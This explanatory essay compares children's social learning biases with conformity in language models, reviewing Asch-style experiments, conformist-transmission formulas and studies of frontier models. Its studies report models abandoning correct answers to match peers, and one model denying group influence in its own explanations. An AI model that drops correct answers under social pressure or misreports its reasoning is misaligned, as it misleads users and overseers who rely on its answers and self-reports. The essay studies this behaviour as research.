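# Social learning biases in language models, and whether they can replace the ones children are born with

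## Children's social learning biases and the proposal that text could supply them

Social learning is learning from other people, whether by watching them, listening to them or using what they have made. Humans depend on it to an unusual degree. *Children as cultural explorers* (Gelpi and Buchsbaum, 2022) retells the case of European expeditions that sea ice trapped in northern Canada. The explorers often died even with ample time and resources, and the notable exceptions were those who learned from the local Inuit how to clothe, feed and shelter themselves. Every child starts out in a similar position. A social learning bias is a systematic tendency to learn more from some people, some majorities or some kinds of content than from others, and children show several of these biases from an early age. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn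 from other people, through an enormous body of human writing. It is an open question whether they pick up similar biases from that writing, and whether such biases could serve the same purpose for a model as they do for a child.

Social learning biases matter for values because two learners can draw different lessons from the same instruction. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, a written dialogue with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the blogger Scott Alexander used the example of a child whose parents punish them for stealing. The child might conclude that stealing is wrong, or that getting caught is bad. Alexander supposed that most children learn some mixture of the two and end up with a real aversion to stealing, while a few learn only to avoid being caught. Both lessons fit the punishment equally well, so something in the learner has to determine which one the child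 mostly learns, such as how much the parents' disapproval matters to the child, whether other children seem to keep the rule, or whether the child remembers a story about a thief.

In an experiment with adults, the same demonstrations likewise led people to copy different players, depending on their own goals. Taylor-Davies, Droop and Lucas (2023), in *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity*, had people collect coloured gems on an on-screen grid and assigned each person one of two scoring schemes. Everyone watched the same two simulated players, one for each scheme. When the researchers hid the gems' locations, 63 of 72 participants followed the player whose earlier choices suited their own scheme. When new gems of unknown value appeared, most participants (50 of 72 on one level, 55 on the next) kept copying the same player.

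One commenter on the Alexander–Yudkowsky dialogue doubted that parental punishment does much to shape adult ethics, citing studies of heritability and the way people slip back into childhood roles when they visit their families. On that view, the rewards that matter are inside the child's head, and parents influence them only indirectly. If this is right, the learner's own makeup matters even more than Alexander's example suggests.

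### The biases

Copying has to be selective to be worth doing. Gelpi and Buchsbaum cite theoretical work in which a learner who copies indiscriminately has no inherent advantage over one who ignores others and learns by trial and error. The biases below make copying selective, though one or two of them seem indiscriminate at first.

Conformist transmission means copying the majority at a rate higher than its share of the population. In a school where 70% of the children carry their bags on one shoulder, a new pupil who copies one schoolmate at random has a 70% chance of picking up the habit. Conformist transmission requires a chance above 70%, and *Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* (2019) explains the definition with the same figure. With random copying, the habit stays at 70% on average from one intake of pupils to the next. If the chance that a new pupil joins the majority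 is higher than the majority's share, for every majority short of the whole school, the share climbs until nearly everyone has the habit. Researchers on cultural change care about the definition because this bias makes each group more uniform and keeps neighbouring groups different from one another, even when people move between them.

The strategy can also be sensible when people judge independently. If three people are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 78% of the time, but this gain disappears if all three got their answer from the same fourth person.

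Conformity differs from conformist transmission, though social psychologists and biologists have used the same word for both. *Dogs (Canis familiaris) stick to what they have learned* (2018) uses a distinction from van Leeuwen and Haun, in which conformist transmission concerns individuals who have no answer yet, while conformity means giving up one's own information to go along with the group. A pupil who already carries the bag on both shoulders and switches to match the others has conformed. The pupil may think the others know something, or may just not want to stand out.

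Prestige bias is a tendency to learn more from people whom others respect. A boy might tie his shoelaces the way the school's best footballer does, even though others admire the footballer only for his football. Age and standing can also influence whom children copy. Taylor-Davies and colleagues cite a finding that children prefer to copy adults over other children, even when the other children know more about the task.

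Selective trust means believing some informants over others because of their record, their expertise or their group. A girl who has heard her uncle call a sheep a goat will ask her grandmother the next time she has a question about animals. Prestige and a good record often go together, but the grandmother can have a good record on animals without a footballer's prestige.

Overimitation is copying actions that visibly do nothing to achieve the goal. For example, a child sees her grandfather tap a jar lid twice before unscrewing it, and from then on she taps it too. Chimpanzees drop such steps once they can see that the steps have no effect, but young children tend to keep them. Gelpi and Buchsbaum explain that this may be a sensible strategy, because someone following a recipe often cannot tell which steps matter but can still get the dish right by copying all of them.

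Their second explanation leads to another bias, the readiness to see a group's habits as rules. For example, a four-year-old whose family always sits in the same places at dinner may object when a visitor takes the father's chair, even though no one ever said the seats were fixed. When an action plainly achieves nothing physical, a child may decide that the person doing it is incompetent, or that this is how things are done here. Preschoolers often take the second view, and even protest when someone leaves out a pointless step. This may be the most important bias in the list for learning values, because it leads children to treat what people do as what people ought to do.

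Content bias is the tendency to notice, remember and pass on some material more easily than other material, whoever it comes from. For example, a child might come home from school remembering every detail of a story about a boy who ate a worm but none of the instructions for the fire drill.

### Natural pedagogy

In *Natural pedagogy* (2009), the developmental psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely offer an account of how a child gets from one example to a general truth, which none of these tendencies explains. A learner observes only particular objects on particular occasions, and would normally need many samples to generalise from them. Communication can reduce that need. If someone points at two aeroplanes and remarks that aeroplanes fly, the listener learns something about aeroplanes in general. Similarly, a person who shows another how to open a milk carton, even without words,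 has shown how to open that kind of carton. Csibra and Gergely propose that human communication is adapted for passing on this kind of knowledge, and they call this natural pedagogy. They suspect that it evolved when toolmaking grew so complicated that an onlooker could no longer work out the purpose of each step by watching.

Csibra and Gergely argue that infants come prepared to learn from adults in three ways. First, infants attend to ostensive signals, which are signs that someone is addressing them, such as eye contact or the high, sing-song speech that adults use with babies. Csibra and Gergely cite evidence that newborns look longer at faces with a direct gaze, and that newborns with deaf parents still prefer baby talk to ordinary speech. Second, after such a signal, infants expect the adult to be referring to something and look for it. Six-month-olds followed an adult's gaze to an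 object only when eye contact or baby talk came first. Third, infants take what they are shown as general knowledge about a kind of thing.

The third is the distinctive part of the theory. Yoon and colleagues showed nine-month-olds films in which an adult either greeted the baby and pointed at an object or just reached for it. A screen then hid the object, and when the screen lifted, either the object had moved or a different one stood in its place. Babies look longer at what surprises them. After the greeting, they looked longer when the object had changed but not when it had moved, and after the reach they did the opposite. Csibra and Gergely think that when someone addresses a baby, the baby remembers what will help it recognise that kind of object again and forgets where the object was.

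A study of 18-month-olds concerns something closer to values. When a toddler happens to see an adult showing delight at an object, the toddler takes this as that person's taste. But if the adult addresses the toddler first, the toddler takes the delight as a lesson that the object is good, and expects other people to like it too. Taking lessons so readily can also keep children from exploring. Gelpi and Buchsbaum describe an experiment in which children explored a toy less, and discovered fewer of its other functions, if an adult had taught them one function.

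The evidence for the third claim is mixed. *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants' Object Encoding* (Thiele, Kalinke and colleagues, 2023) reviews attempts to repeat the hidden-object result. A Japanese team reproduced it in part, and a British team failed in two experiments. In the paper's own study, 36 infants reacted more strongly to a changed object after eye contact with an adult, but eye contact made no difference to how they reacted to a changed position. A second group of 36 showed the same pattern when they only watched two adults make eye contact with each other, which fits poorly with a theory in which being addressed is what matters.

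A simpler explanation is that eye contact and baby talk just catch a baby's attention. Ishikawa and Itakura (2024), in *The development of social learning*, cite a study in which attention-grabbing facial movements made infants follow a gaze much as eye contact does. *Do the Eyes Have It?* (2021), a systematic review, found only a few studies that directly tested the two explanations against each other, and their results were inconsistent. *The effect of ostensive communication on immediate and delayed memory* (2025) reported that people who saw a new action once remembered it better if the demonstrator looked straight at them. Natural pedagogy predicts this result, but the attention explanation might too.

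### What "innate" means

An innate bias, in the sense used here, appears early, develops reliably and is not taught, though experience may still change it. Even Csibra and Gergely use the word cautiously, calling sensitivity to at least some ostensive signals "most likely" innate. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* (2014) describes copying the majority with similar caution, as plausibly a bias that evolution prepared.

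Researchers disagree about what counts as teaching. Some anthropologists report that parents in small-scale societies teach very little, which would be odd if children were born prepared to learn from teaching. Csibra and Gergely reply that these anthropologists have Western schooling in mind. They argue that people everywhere demonstrate, correct and train more than other animals do.

Brandl, Mace and Heyes (2023), in *The cultural evolution of teaching*, argue instead that the ability to teach is a "cognitive gadget" that each child puts together by taking part in teaching, rather than an instinct. Children inherit only a "genetic starter kit": more tolerance of others, more attention to them and motivation to engage with them, and stronger general powers of learning and self-control. As a warning, they note that reading is complex, specialised, automatic and unique to humans, yet plainly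 a cultural invention, so none of those features can show that a skill is inborn. Their argument is about teaching, but the warning also applies to learning from teachers.

Ishikawa and Itakura, however, cite several studies that found no correlation between how selectively infants learn from people and how well they learn in general, which suggests that social learning is more than ordinary learning applied to people. They also note that eye contact and baby talk help less as children grow older, while selective trust persists. Gelpi and Buchsbaum suggest that children may learn from their culture how to balance conforming with acting independently.

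The dispute affects how much a substitute would have to replace. If the biases come from a small starter kit and a lot of social experience, a written record of social experience might supply much of what is needed. If the biases depend on specialised inborn machinery, text would have to make up for that machinery as well.

### How a language model is made

A language model begins as a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. At the start these are random. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, software cuts human text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs the network over it. At every position the network produces a probability for each possible next token, and the training program compares this with the token the human writer actually used. The penalty is

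loss = −log p(next token | all the tokens before it).

The penalty is 0.69 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens. The result is a base model, which can continue any text but has had no training as an assistant.

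Predicting the next word draws on a good deal of knowledge about people. In a story, for example, everyone else at the table might order the soup before the waiter turns to Anna. A network that assigns "soup" a high probability will on average incur a smaller penalty than one that gives every dish on the menu the same probability, because people in stories, as in life, tend to order what the others have ordered.

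Hillier, Tan and Jiang (2024), in *Social Learning Through Interactions with Other Agents*, describe pretraining as arguably a form of imitation, since the network learns to reproduce what people have produced. But they note that it may only reproduce actions and outcomes, which the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello distinguishes from true imitation, in which a child grasps what the adult intends. They add that the network has no one to interact with while it trains and needs far more material than a child. GPT-3, a model from 2020, trained on over 200 billion tokens, whereas an average twelve-year-old has encountered roughly 100 million words.

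Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In the classic method, which Hillier and colleagues summarise, developers first train the model on demonstrations of good answers. They then have people compare pairs of answers, and train a second model to predict which one people prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give answers that the second model scores highly. According to Anthropic's *Assistant axis*, a model learns to simulate characters such as heroes, villains, philosophers and programmers during pretraining, and post-training then selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and makes it the central one.

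Once people are using the model, it can also learn in context, that is, from material in the prompt or conversation. For example, if a user tells the model that nine out of ten colleagues prefer one answer, its reply may shift. The weights don't change, so the effect lasts only while that material remains in the context.

### Two forms of the substitution claim

A child's biases help shape the child's values as they form, whereas a model's biases, if it has any, are a product of training. A network with random weights has no preference among sources, and the loss counts each token in the same way whether a respected judge or a crank wrote it. (Developers do favour some sources when they filter or repeat documents, but then the bias is theirs.) Alexander described this difference in the dialogue with Yudkowsky. Evolution and childhood are separate processes that run at different times, he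 said, whereas in AI training both seem to happen in one step. Some commenters objected that it is better to compare evolution to the engineer who designs the network and its learning rule, and childhood to training. On either comparison, an ordinary language model enters pretraining without any social learning bias.

A bias that arises during pretraining could still come early enough to affect what the model learns from later text, how it generalises from the demonstrations and preferences used in post-training, or whom it believes in a conversation. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) points out that pretraining typically accounts for most of the computation and data used to train a modern model, but that its role in shaping dispositions is understudied.

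Alexander asked Yudkowsky whether evolution inclines people to interpret reward and punishment morally, so that a mind without this inclination would learn only to comply on the surface. Yudkowsky said yes, and added that several other things would go wrong at the same time. He thought nobody could expect to treat an AI like a child and get the result that a child's particular mechanisms produce. The substitution claim, which has two forms, is one possible answer to him. It holds that pretraining on human text gives a model tendencies that can serve the same function as children's inborn social learning biases.

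In the strong form of the proposal, training on enough human writing instils the biases in the model itself. It would give more weight to majorities, reliable informants and respected people, and would treat a group's regular habits as rules for its own conduct. These would be dispositions, meaning stable tendencies that show across situations when the model answers as itself. A developer who then trained the model not to deceive people could hope that it would learn this roughly as most children learn not to steal.

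In the weak form, text teaches a model to describe and simulate the biases. The model can predict that Anna will order the soup, explain why, and write convincing dialogue for her, without having any tendency of its own to go along with the others at the table. The same developer would then have a model that can predict what a well-disposed child would conclude from the training, but that may or may not draw the same conclusion itself.

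A critic in the discussion under the essay *Nature less than nurture for AIs* gave the argument for stopping at the weak form. The critic said that children play together because their brains make them want to, whereas a model that has learned only to predict would say "I'm hungry" where people usually say it, never because it was hungry. The essay's author replied that social behaviour could be useful for prediction, since models that learned together would need information from one another and so would do better if they communicated honestly. The critic thought this had changed the subject, because the proposal still began with models trained on internet text. *Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the difficulty of aligning AI, treats that starting point as a basic difference from brains, because today's language models get their competent behaviour largely by imitation, turning observations directly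 into behaviour.

That difference can also count in favour of the strong form. If observed behaviour turns directly into the model's behaviour, a tendency found throughout human writing might carry over with the rest, without any inner drive. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the AI assistant people talk to as something roughly like a character in a story that the model generates. If post-training reliably selects a character who trusts good informants and respects a group's rules, the model simulates those biases in every conversation, and it is hard to say what a disposition would add without tests that separate disposition from simulation. Much depends on whether there is anything besides the character. Anthropic's paper leaves open whether post-training also gives a model goals beyond producing plausible text, and agency that does not belong to any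 character it simulates.

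## Following a majority

Most tests of conformity in language models adapt an experiment from the early 1950s, which Solomon Asch (1955) described in *Opinions and Social Pressure*. Seven to nine male college students sat in a classroom and looked at two cards, one showing a single line and the other showing three. Each student in turn said aloud which of the three lines matched the single line in length. All but one of the students were working for Asch, and they gave the same wrong answer on 12 of the 18 rounds. The real subject sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of their answers before giving his own. People who do this task alone make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects sided with the group's wrong answer 36.8% of the time.

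About a quarter of the subjects never went along with the group, while some did so nearly every time. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), a critique of how psychologists present the experiment, points out that roughly two thirds of the critical answers were independent. The basic result has held up well. In *The power of social influence*, Franzen and Mader (2023) recruited 210 people at a Swiss university and found an error rate of 33%, which fell to 25% when they paid for correct answers. They also cite a review of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%.

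Asch also varied the size of the group. A single opponent led subjects into error 3.6% of the time, two opponents 13.6% and three 31.8%. Beyond three, the rate stayed between 31% and 37%, even with fifteen opponents. Whether the majority was unanimous mattered much more than its size. Subjects with one truthful partner made a quarter as many errors. Even a dissenter whose answer was further from the truth than the majority's cut the error rate to 9%.

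In interviews after Asch's experiment, some of the participants who went along with the majority most often said they had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right", and others said they had not wanted to spoil the experimenter's results. The experiment therefore mixes what psychologists call informational conformity, where people follow others because others' answers are evidence about what is true, and normative conformity, where people follow others to be accepted or to avoid disapproval.

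### The experiment as a prompt

To run the experiment on a language model, researchers put the whole scene into text. The prompt describes an experiment with several participants, sets a question, lists the answers that the others have supposedly given, and asks for the model's own. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, did this with four small open models. They first asked each question with no one else present and noted the answer. Then they asked it again after up to nine other participants had all given the same different answer. From the second round they calculated two numbers:

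conformity level = questions on which the model gives the others' answer ÷ all questions

resistance level = questions on which the model keeps its original answer ÷ all questions

Suppose a model switches to the group's answer on 60 questions out of 200, keeps its own on 120, and gives a third answer on the remaining 20. Its conformity level is 30% and its resistance level is 60%. Among factual questions, the researchers used only those the model had answered correctly by itself, so every switch on these was a mistake.

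All four models conformed to some degree, on both opinion and factual questions, and generally more as the group grew. When the other participants gave a random mixture of wrong answers, the accuracy of the one model tested this way barely fell, so the crowded prompt was not the cause. Across 57 school and university subjects, that model conformed more where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.777 between accuracy and conformity. The models also conformed more on questions where they were initially less confident. Adding one participant who gave a different wrong answer reduced conformity, as it did in Asch's experiments, though mainly in the two models that conformed most.

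Following a majority differs from sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with their users. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) points out that the peers in these experiments agree only with one another and never address the model.

Some of the conformity that Zhu and colleagues measured is probably repetition, which has no counterpart in Asch's classroom. Language models readily continue a pattern they find in a text, and six identical answers in a row form a pattern whether or not six people gave them. The researchers had noticed that the model paid excessive attention to the repeated answer. One remedy they tried was to replace the row of answers with a single sentence in which the organiser reported that all earlier participants had chosen B. The model still learned how the group had voted, but it conformed less.

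*Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) tests how a model responds to its peers' answers, in some cases after it has seen how they answered earlier questions. Its benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly reasoning puzzles, and five set-ups. In the first three, the model answers alone, after six peers have all given the right answer, or after six have all given a wrong one. In the fourth, called Trust, the peers are right for several rounds and then wrong. The fifth, Doubt, reverses that order. No one tells the model which answers were correct. The main measure is the share of questions that the model gets right alone but wrong in the group.

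When six peers gave wrong answers and the model had no history with them, GPT-4o lost 24.4% of its right answers, Llama 3.1 405B lost 10%, and the small Qwen2-7B lost 95.3%. The largest models from five families lost 23.5% on average, rising to 31.3% under Trust and 47.2% under Doubt. Weng and colleagues count all three averages as conformity, but the Doubt figure is closer to the opposite. In Doubt, the peers end with the right answer, so a model that knew it goes wrong by turning away from them, which is evidence of distrust.

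Larger models kept their right answers more often. The share kept under both Trust and Doubt rose from 19.6% in Qwen2-7B to 57.6% in Qwen2-72B. But the effect of dissent was less regular than in people. When one of the six peers disagreed with the others, Qwen2-72B's error rate went up from about 30% to about 40%.

The researchers also asked two models to explain answers in which they had conformed to the group. Llama3-70B acknowledged the group's influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2-72B in only 7 of 260. Asch's subjects also underestimated how often they had conformed, so a denial from a model or a person is weak evidence that the group had no effect.

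### Six frontier models

All of these models are now old. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six current ones in October 2026: GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. They had the models fill in a missing word, because they wanted a task as natural for a language model as comparing lines is for a person. One of their ten sentences is about hikers who keep climbing because they have heard about the view at the top, and the blank comes before "view".

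Each model first filled each blank 100 times with no options given. Any word it wrote at least five times counted as one of its own. Another model then supplied words that fitted the grammar but that the tested model had never written, either near, medium or far in meaning from its favourite. The tested model then answered multiple-choice questions, each offering a pair of these words and two fillers. It answered each question 100 times alone, then 100 times each after one, two, five and ten other participants had answered. These participants always gave whichever word of the pair the model had chosen less often when alone. The measure is the change in that word's share of the model's answers, in percentage points.

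In its answers about the hikers, for example, GPT-6 Sol most often wrote "breathtaking" and sometimes "spectacular". When offered both words, it chose "spectacular" in none of 100 trials when it answered alone, in 9 when one other participant had given that word, and in 99 when two had. It almost never switched to "impressive", the medium word, even when ten participants had given it, and it never switched to "obstructed", the far word.

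Averaged over all models and sentences, the results with ten participants were as follows.

| The others' word, against the model's favourite | Rise in its share of answers | Questions with a significant rise at some group size |
|---|---|---|
| Another of the model's own words | 49 points | 31 of 36 |
| Near in meaning | 30 points | 38 of 60 |
| Medium | 24 points | 28 of 60 |
| Far | 0 points | 0 of 60 |

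The difference between near and medium words could be due to chance, but the other differences are clear. When the model had to choose between a near and a medium word, with its favourite absent, the rise was 43 points. All six models moved towards the group, and for their own words the shift ranged from 33 points in Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 in Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two significant shifts went the other way. In one, a model chose "deserted" over "empty" in 43 of 100 trials when it answered alone, but in only 2 after five participants had all given "deserted".

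A single peer had more effect on the models than a single opponent had on Asch's subjects, producing a rise of 22 points for the models' own words. The average effect increased with the number of peers up to five, then changed by less than three points between five and ten. The researchers did not test three or four peers, so the effect may have levelled off sooner. GPT-6 Sol moved less with ten peers than with five.

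Rajasekaran and Vasileiou compare switching to one of the model's own words to informational influence, and switching to a word it had never written to normative influence, though they do not claim that a model feels social pressure. The second comparison holds only loosely, because nothing in the prompt hints at approval or rejection, and a model might adopt a good synonym simply because someone suggested it.

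The row for far words is the closest match to Asch's wrong lines, and there the models did not yield at all. Some of Asch's subjects yielded even when the lines differed by seven inches, but the frontier models conformed only when the group's answer was also reasonable. This limits the learning of values less than it may seem, because much of what a child picks up from a majority, such as which shoulder to carry a school bag on, is a choice between acceptable options. However, the experiment used only ten sentences, and each prompt listed the participants' identical answers one under another, so repetition may again have added to the effect.

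### Copying more than the majority's share

A model that yields to a unanimous group may or may not show conformist transmission, which means copying a majority more often than its share of the population would predict. The standard formula comes from Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, and *Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* sets out the reasoning behind it.

Imagine that a new pupil looks at three schoolmates picked at random. If all three carry their bags the same way, the pupil copies them. If they are split two to one, the pupil copies the two with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D is the strength of the bias. With D at 0 the probability is two thirds, the same as copying one of the three at random. With D at 1 the pupil always follows the two. Let x be the share of the school that carries bags on one shoulder. The chance that the new pupil does the same is

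x' = x³ + 3x²(1 − x)(2/3 + D/3) + 3x(1 − x)²(1/3 − D/3)

The three terms cover trios with three, two and one of the one-shoulder pupils. The sum simplifies to

x' = x + D x(1 − x)(2x − 1)

With a bias of 0.3 and a school where 70% of pupils have the habit, this gives 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4, or about 0.725. That is an increase of only 2.5 percentage points, but if each intake of pupils replaces the last, the habit reaches about 95% after ten intakes.

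If the whole school has the habit, x is 1, so the factor (1 − x) is 0 and D has no effect. A pupil who copies one schoolmate at random then behaves the same as one who always sides with the majority. For the same reason, an experiment in which every peer agrees can show whether a model will give up its own answer for the group's, but not whether it copies disproportionately, however many peers there are. To measure D, an experimenter has to make the peers disagree and vary how many give each answer.

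In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) varied the share of peers who disagreed with the model. They put 45 yes-or-no questions about green energy, vaccination and responsible AI to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each prompt included an answer the model had supposedly given before and the percentages of its ten peers who agreed and disagreed with it. They raised the disagreement from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points and asked 30 times at each step. The prompt contained percentages and no list of answers, so repeated answers cannot explain the results.

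The share of answers the model changed rose in an S-shaped curve as more peers disagreed. Proportional copying would give a straight line, with 30% of answers changing when 30% of peers disagree. The model hardly ever changed its answer when few peers disagreed, switched abruptly around a threshold, and nearly always changed its answer above that. Gemini's threshold was typically over 70%. GPT-4o-mini, tested on a smaller set of questions, switched at 40% to 50%, so a dissenting minority could be enough to change its answer.

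Neither curve shows clean conformist transmission, which would have its threshold at exactly 50%. Gemini usually kept its answer when facing a 60% majority, so it copied that majority less than proportionally, but it copied a 90% majority more than proportionally. The likely reason is that the prompt included an earlier answer, supposedly the model's own. A model that simply sided with the larger group, but counted its own earlier answer as four peers, would have a threshold of 70%. GPT-4o-mini seems to have given the earlier answer no weight or even negative weight, perhaps because being asked again suggests that the first answer was wrong.

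The threshold also depended on the direction of the change. On questions about what it valued, Gemini gave up a "yes" only when 85% of peers disagreed, but gave up a "no" at 63%. On questions about its feelings the pattern reversed, and it gave up a "yes" at 63% but a "no" only at 93%. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compare this with human negativity bias. The wording of the questions could also explain some of it. Several of the questions about feelings asked whether the model felt positive about green energy because of one particular benefit, and it is easier to answer "no" to that than to a general question about green energy's value.

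The steepness of the curves also needs careful interpretation. *Conformity in mate choice* notes that Boyd and Richerson's formula cannot produce a very steep curve near 50%, because its learners see only three people and often misjudge which side is larger. Even with the conformity parameter D at its maximum, only 78% of newcomers adopt an option held by a 70% majority. A language model that reads the exact percentages does not have this problem. *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* uses a more flexible formula, which raises each option's share to a power f and divides by the total. At 70%, an f of 1 gives proportional copying, an f of 2 gives about 84%, and higher values approach a sharp switch. *Bugs and features* (2017), drawing on research on animals and people, warns that an S-shaped curve across a population can arise without any individual bias towards the majority. This can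 happen in an experiment where many individuals already have one habit or the other when the test begins. Gemini was in much the same position, because it started with a ready-made earlier answer.

A cleaner test would ask the model a question on which it has no view, such as what the people of an invented village call a certain tool. The prompt would contain no earlier answer, and the test would vary widely how many villagers give each answer.

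### How children weigh majorities

Experiments with children face the same problem. Sibilsky, Colleran and colleagues (2022), in *Expanding the understanding of majority-bias in children's social learning*, showed 270 children in Vanuatu a film about a box with three coloured openings. Three children each dropped a ball into the same opening, and a fourth child dropped a ball into another opening three times. Both openings gave a toy. A child who copies one of the four at random will choose the majority's opening three times out of four, which could easily be mistaken for a majority bias.

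Of the children, 41% chose the majority's opening, 46% the single child's and 13% the one that no one had used. The order of the film had a much larger effect, with the odds of choosing an option 9.4 times higher if it was shown first. The researchers combined these results with data from 629 children in eight other societies and estimated how likely children were to be using each of seven strategies. The estimated probability that a child was truly following the majority was between 9% and 18%, depending on the society. This strategy was somewhat more common among the youngest and oldest children than among those in between, though the evidence for this pattern is modest. Only 107 of the 270 children remembered both the colours and the fact that more children had used one of them. The task is much easier for a language model that is told the majority's choice directly, as in "75% answered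 the opposite".

Children respond very differently when the majority is unanimous. *Social conformity persists at least one day in 6-year-old children* cites a version of Asch's experiment in which 85% of three- to five-year-olds deferred to three classmates, compared with 42% of six- to eight-year-olds. Sibilsky and colleagues cite work by Morgan and colleagues that varied the level of agreement among informants. Children under six followed the majority less than in proportion to its size, and children followed it more than proportionally only from about age seven. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that young children can readily yield to a unanimous group without having the bias in Boyd and Richerson's formula.

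If young children mostly lack a strong conformist bias, a model does not need one to resemble them, which makes the substitution claim easier to support. However, children and models differ in how long the group's influence lasts. The title of the study of six-year-olds indicates that they still conformed a day later. The models in these experiments conformed only in context, so the group's influence ended with the prompt.

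### Bias or sound inference?

Following other people when unsure can be good reasoning. Suppose there are two possible answers, and each peer is right 70% of the time and judges independently. Each peer who disagrees multiplies the odds of the other answer by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. Someone who is 60% sure of an answer should therefore switch when one peer disagrees. Someone who is 90% sure should switch when three disagree, and someone who is 99% sure should switch when six do. By this arithmetic, even Asch's subjects had reason to doubt their own answers, because they knew that other people judge lines about as well as they do.

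Much of the evidence fits this account. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested yielded more on hard questions and when they were less confident. *Herd Behavior* (2025) also found that models yielded more when they were less confident, and when their peers seemed confident. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), five of six models conformed more when told that their peers had further information. The frontier models followed the group when choosing between near-synonyms but ignored it when its word made no sense. Similarly, *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence* found that the adolescents who were least certain of their preferences moved furthest towards those of a peer.

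Other results do not look like sound reasoning. Summarizing six identical answers in one sentence, instead of listing them in a column, reduced conformity, though the format should not matter to a sound reasoner. Two of the four models in Zhu and colleagues' experiments conformed more when the peers sounded unsure, even though hesitant peers are weaker evidence than confident ones. GPT-6 Sol shifted less with ten participants than with five, which is odd if each participant adds evidence but might make sense if ten identical answers look staged.

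It is harder to judge whether the members of a majority have independent evidence, and small children fail to do so. Gelpí, Otsubo and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Sensitivity to Shared Information and Personal Experience*, asked four- and five-year-olds which of two jars some toys had come from. Most of the informants named the same jar. Sometimes each of them had seen a different toy, and sometimes they had all seen the same one, so their agreement should have counted as only one observation. The children followed the majority equally often in both cases. They also gave more weight to a toy they had seen themselves than an ideal reasoner would. Adults in an earlier study with a similar task distinguished shared from separate evidence, though other research finds that adults often miss the difference when no one points it out.

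The same question arises when the peers are other language models, since copies of one model are likely to share their mistakes. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that conformity in such groups raised accuracy when the peers were reliable but spread confident errors when the early majority was wrong. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) found that models moved towards their peers more strongly than people did in group discussions. A single switch to a worse majority could cancel the benefit of having a group in those discussions, although moving further than people is not necessarily a mistake.

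In BenchForm, models mostly followed correct peers more readily than mistaken ones. Qwen2-72B switched to the right answer on 56.1% of the questions it had got wrong alone when its peers were right, and gave up 28.9% of its right answers when they were wrong. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports the opposite tendency. Neither result settles whether models favour correct peers unless the model was equally confident on both sets of questions, because a sound reasoner should give up a guess more readily than something it knows.

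So inference explains much of the models' conformity, and the prompt's layout and tone explain some of the rest. The tendency can still be a social learning bias, because such a bias can be sensible. A child who follows the majority because it is usually right still ends up with the majority's habits. But the inference account works best for questions with a true answer. A model that treats a group only as evidence about facts can learn from it what most people value without having any reason to value it too. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, answers to opinion questions did shift towards the group, but the changed answers could be guesses about which reply the setting calls for.

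## Conformity to one's own group and under observation

People also go along with a group to stay on good terms with it. A boy whose friends have all praised a film may say he liked it too, even if he found it dull. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the social psychologists Deutsch and Gerard called this motive normative influence, defined it as an influence to meet other people's expectations, and distinguished it from informational influence. The two usually occur together, but people sometimes repeat opinions they think are false, or believe an opponent they have no wish to please.

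Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 students with Asch's lines. In the version closest to his, a student sat in view of three accomplices and everyone answered aloud. In the anonymous version, partitions separated the students, who answered by pressing buttons, and lights on each student's panel showed what the others had supposedly chosen. The others' answers were wrong on 24 rounds, and students followed them an average of 7.1 times when face to face and 5.9 times when anonymous. Deutsch and Gerard thought the gap would have been wider if every student had understood that nobody could identify their answers.

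The effect was much larger when the experimenters told students in the anonymous version that they were a team and that the five most accurate teams would win theatre tickets. Errors rose to 12.5, although every error reduced the team's chance of a prize. Seven of these 15 students later mentioned feeling an obligation to the others, while nobody did in the anonymous version without teams. Social expectations could also help students resist the group. Students who wrote down and signed their own answer before learning the others' made only 1.4 errors when anonymous and 2.5 when face to face.

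In *Group Size and Conformity*, Bond analysed 125 experiments of this type. He argued that normative influence is probably stronger when people answer in public and face to face with the majority, and informational influence is stronger when they answer in private.

Preschoolers already treat the two situations differently. In *Conformity to Peer Pressure in Preschool Children* (2011), Haun and Tomasello gave four-year-olds, in groups of four, picture books that looked identical. Each left-hand page showed a family of animals in three sizes, and the children had to say whether the single animal on the facing page was the daddy, the mommy or the baby. On some pages, one child's book differed from the other three. That child always answered last, after hearing three classmates correctly describe their own books and so agree on what looked like an obvious mistake.

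In the second experiment, each child answered aloud when a lamp was on and pointed silently when it was off, so that only the experimenter saw the answer. The 18 children with the odd book gave the others' answer on 31.5% of the conflicting pages when they spoke, but on 9.3% when they pointed. They switched between speaking and pointing from one page to the next, so most of them had evidently not changed their minds about the pictures.

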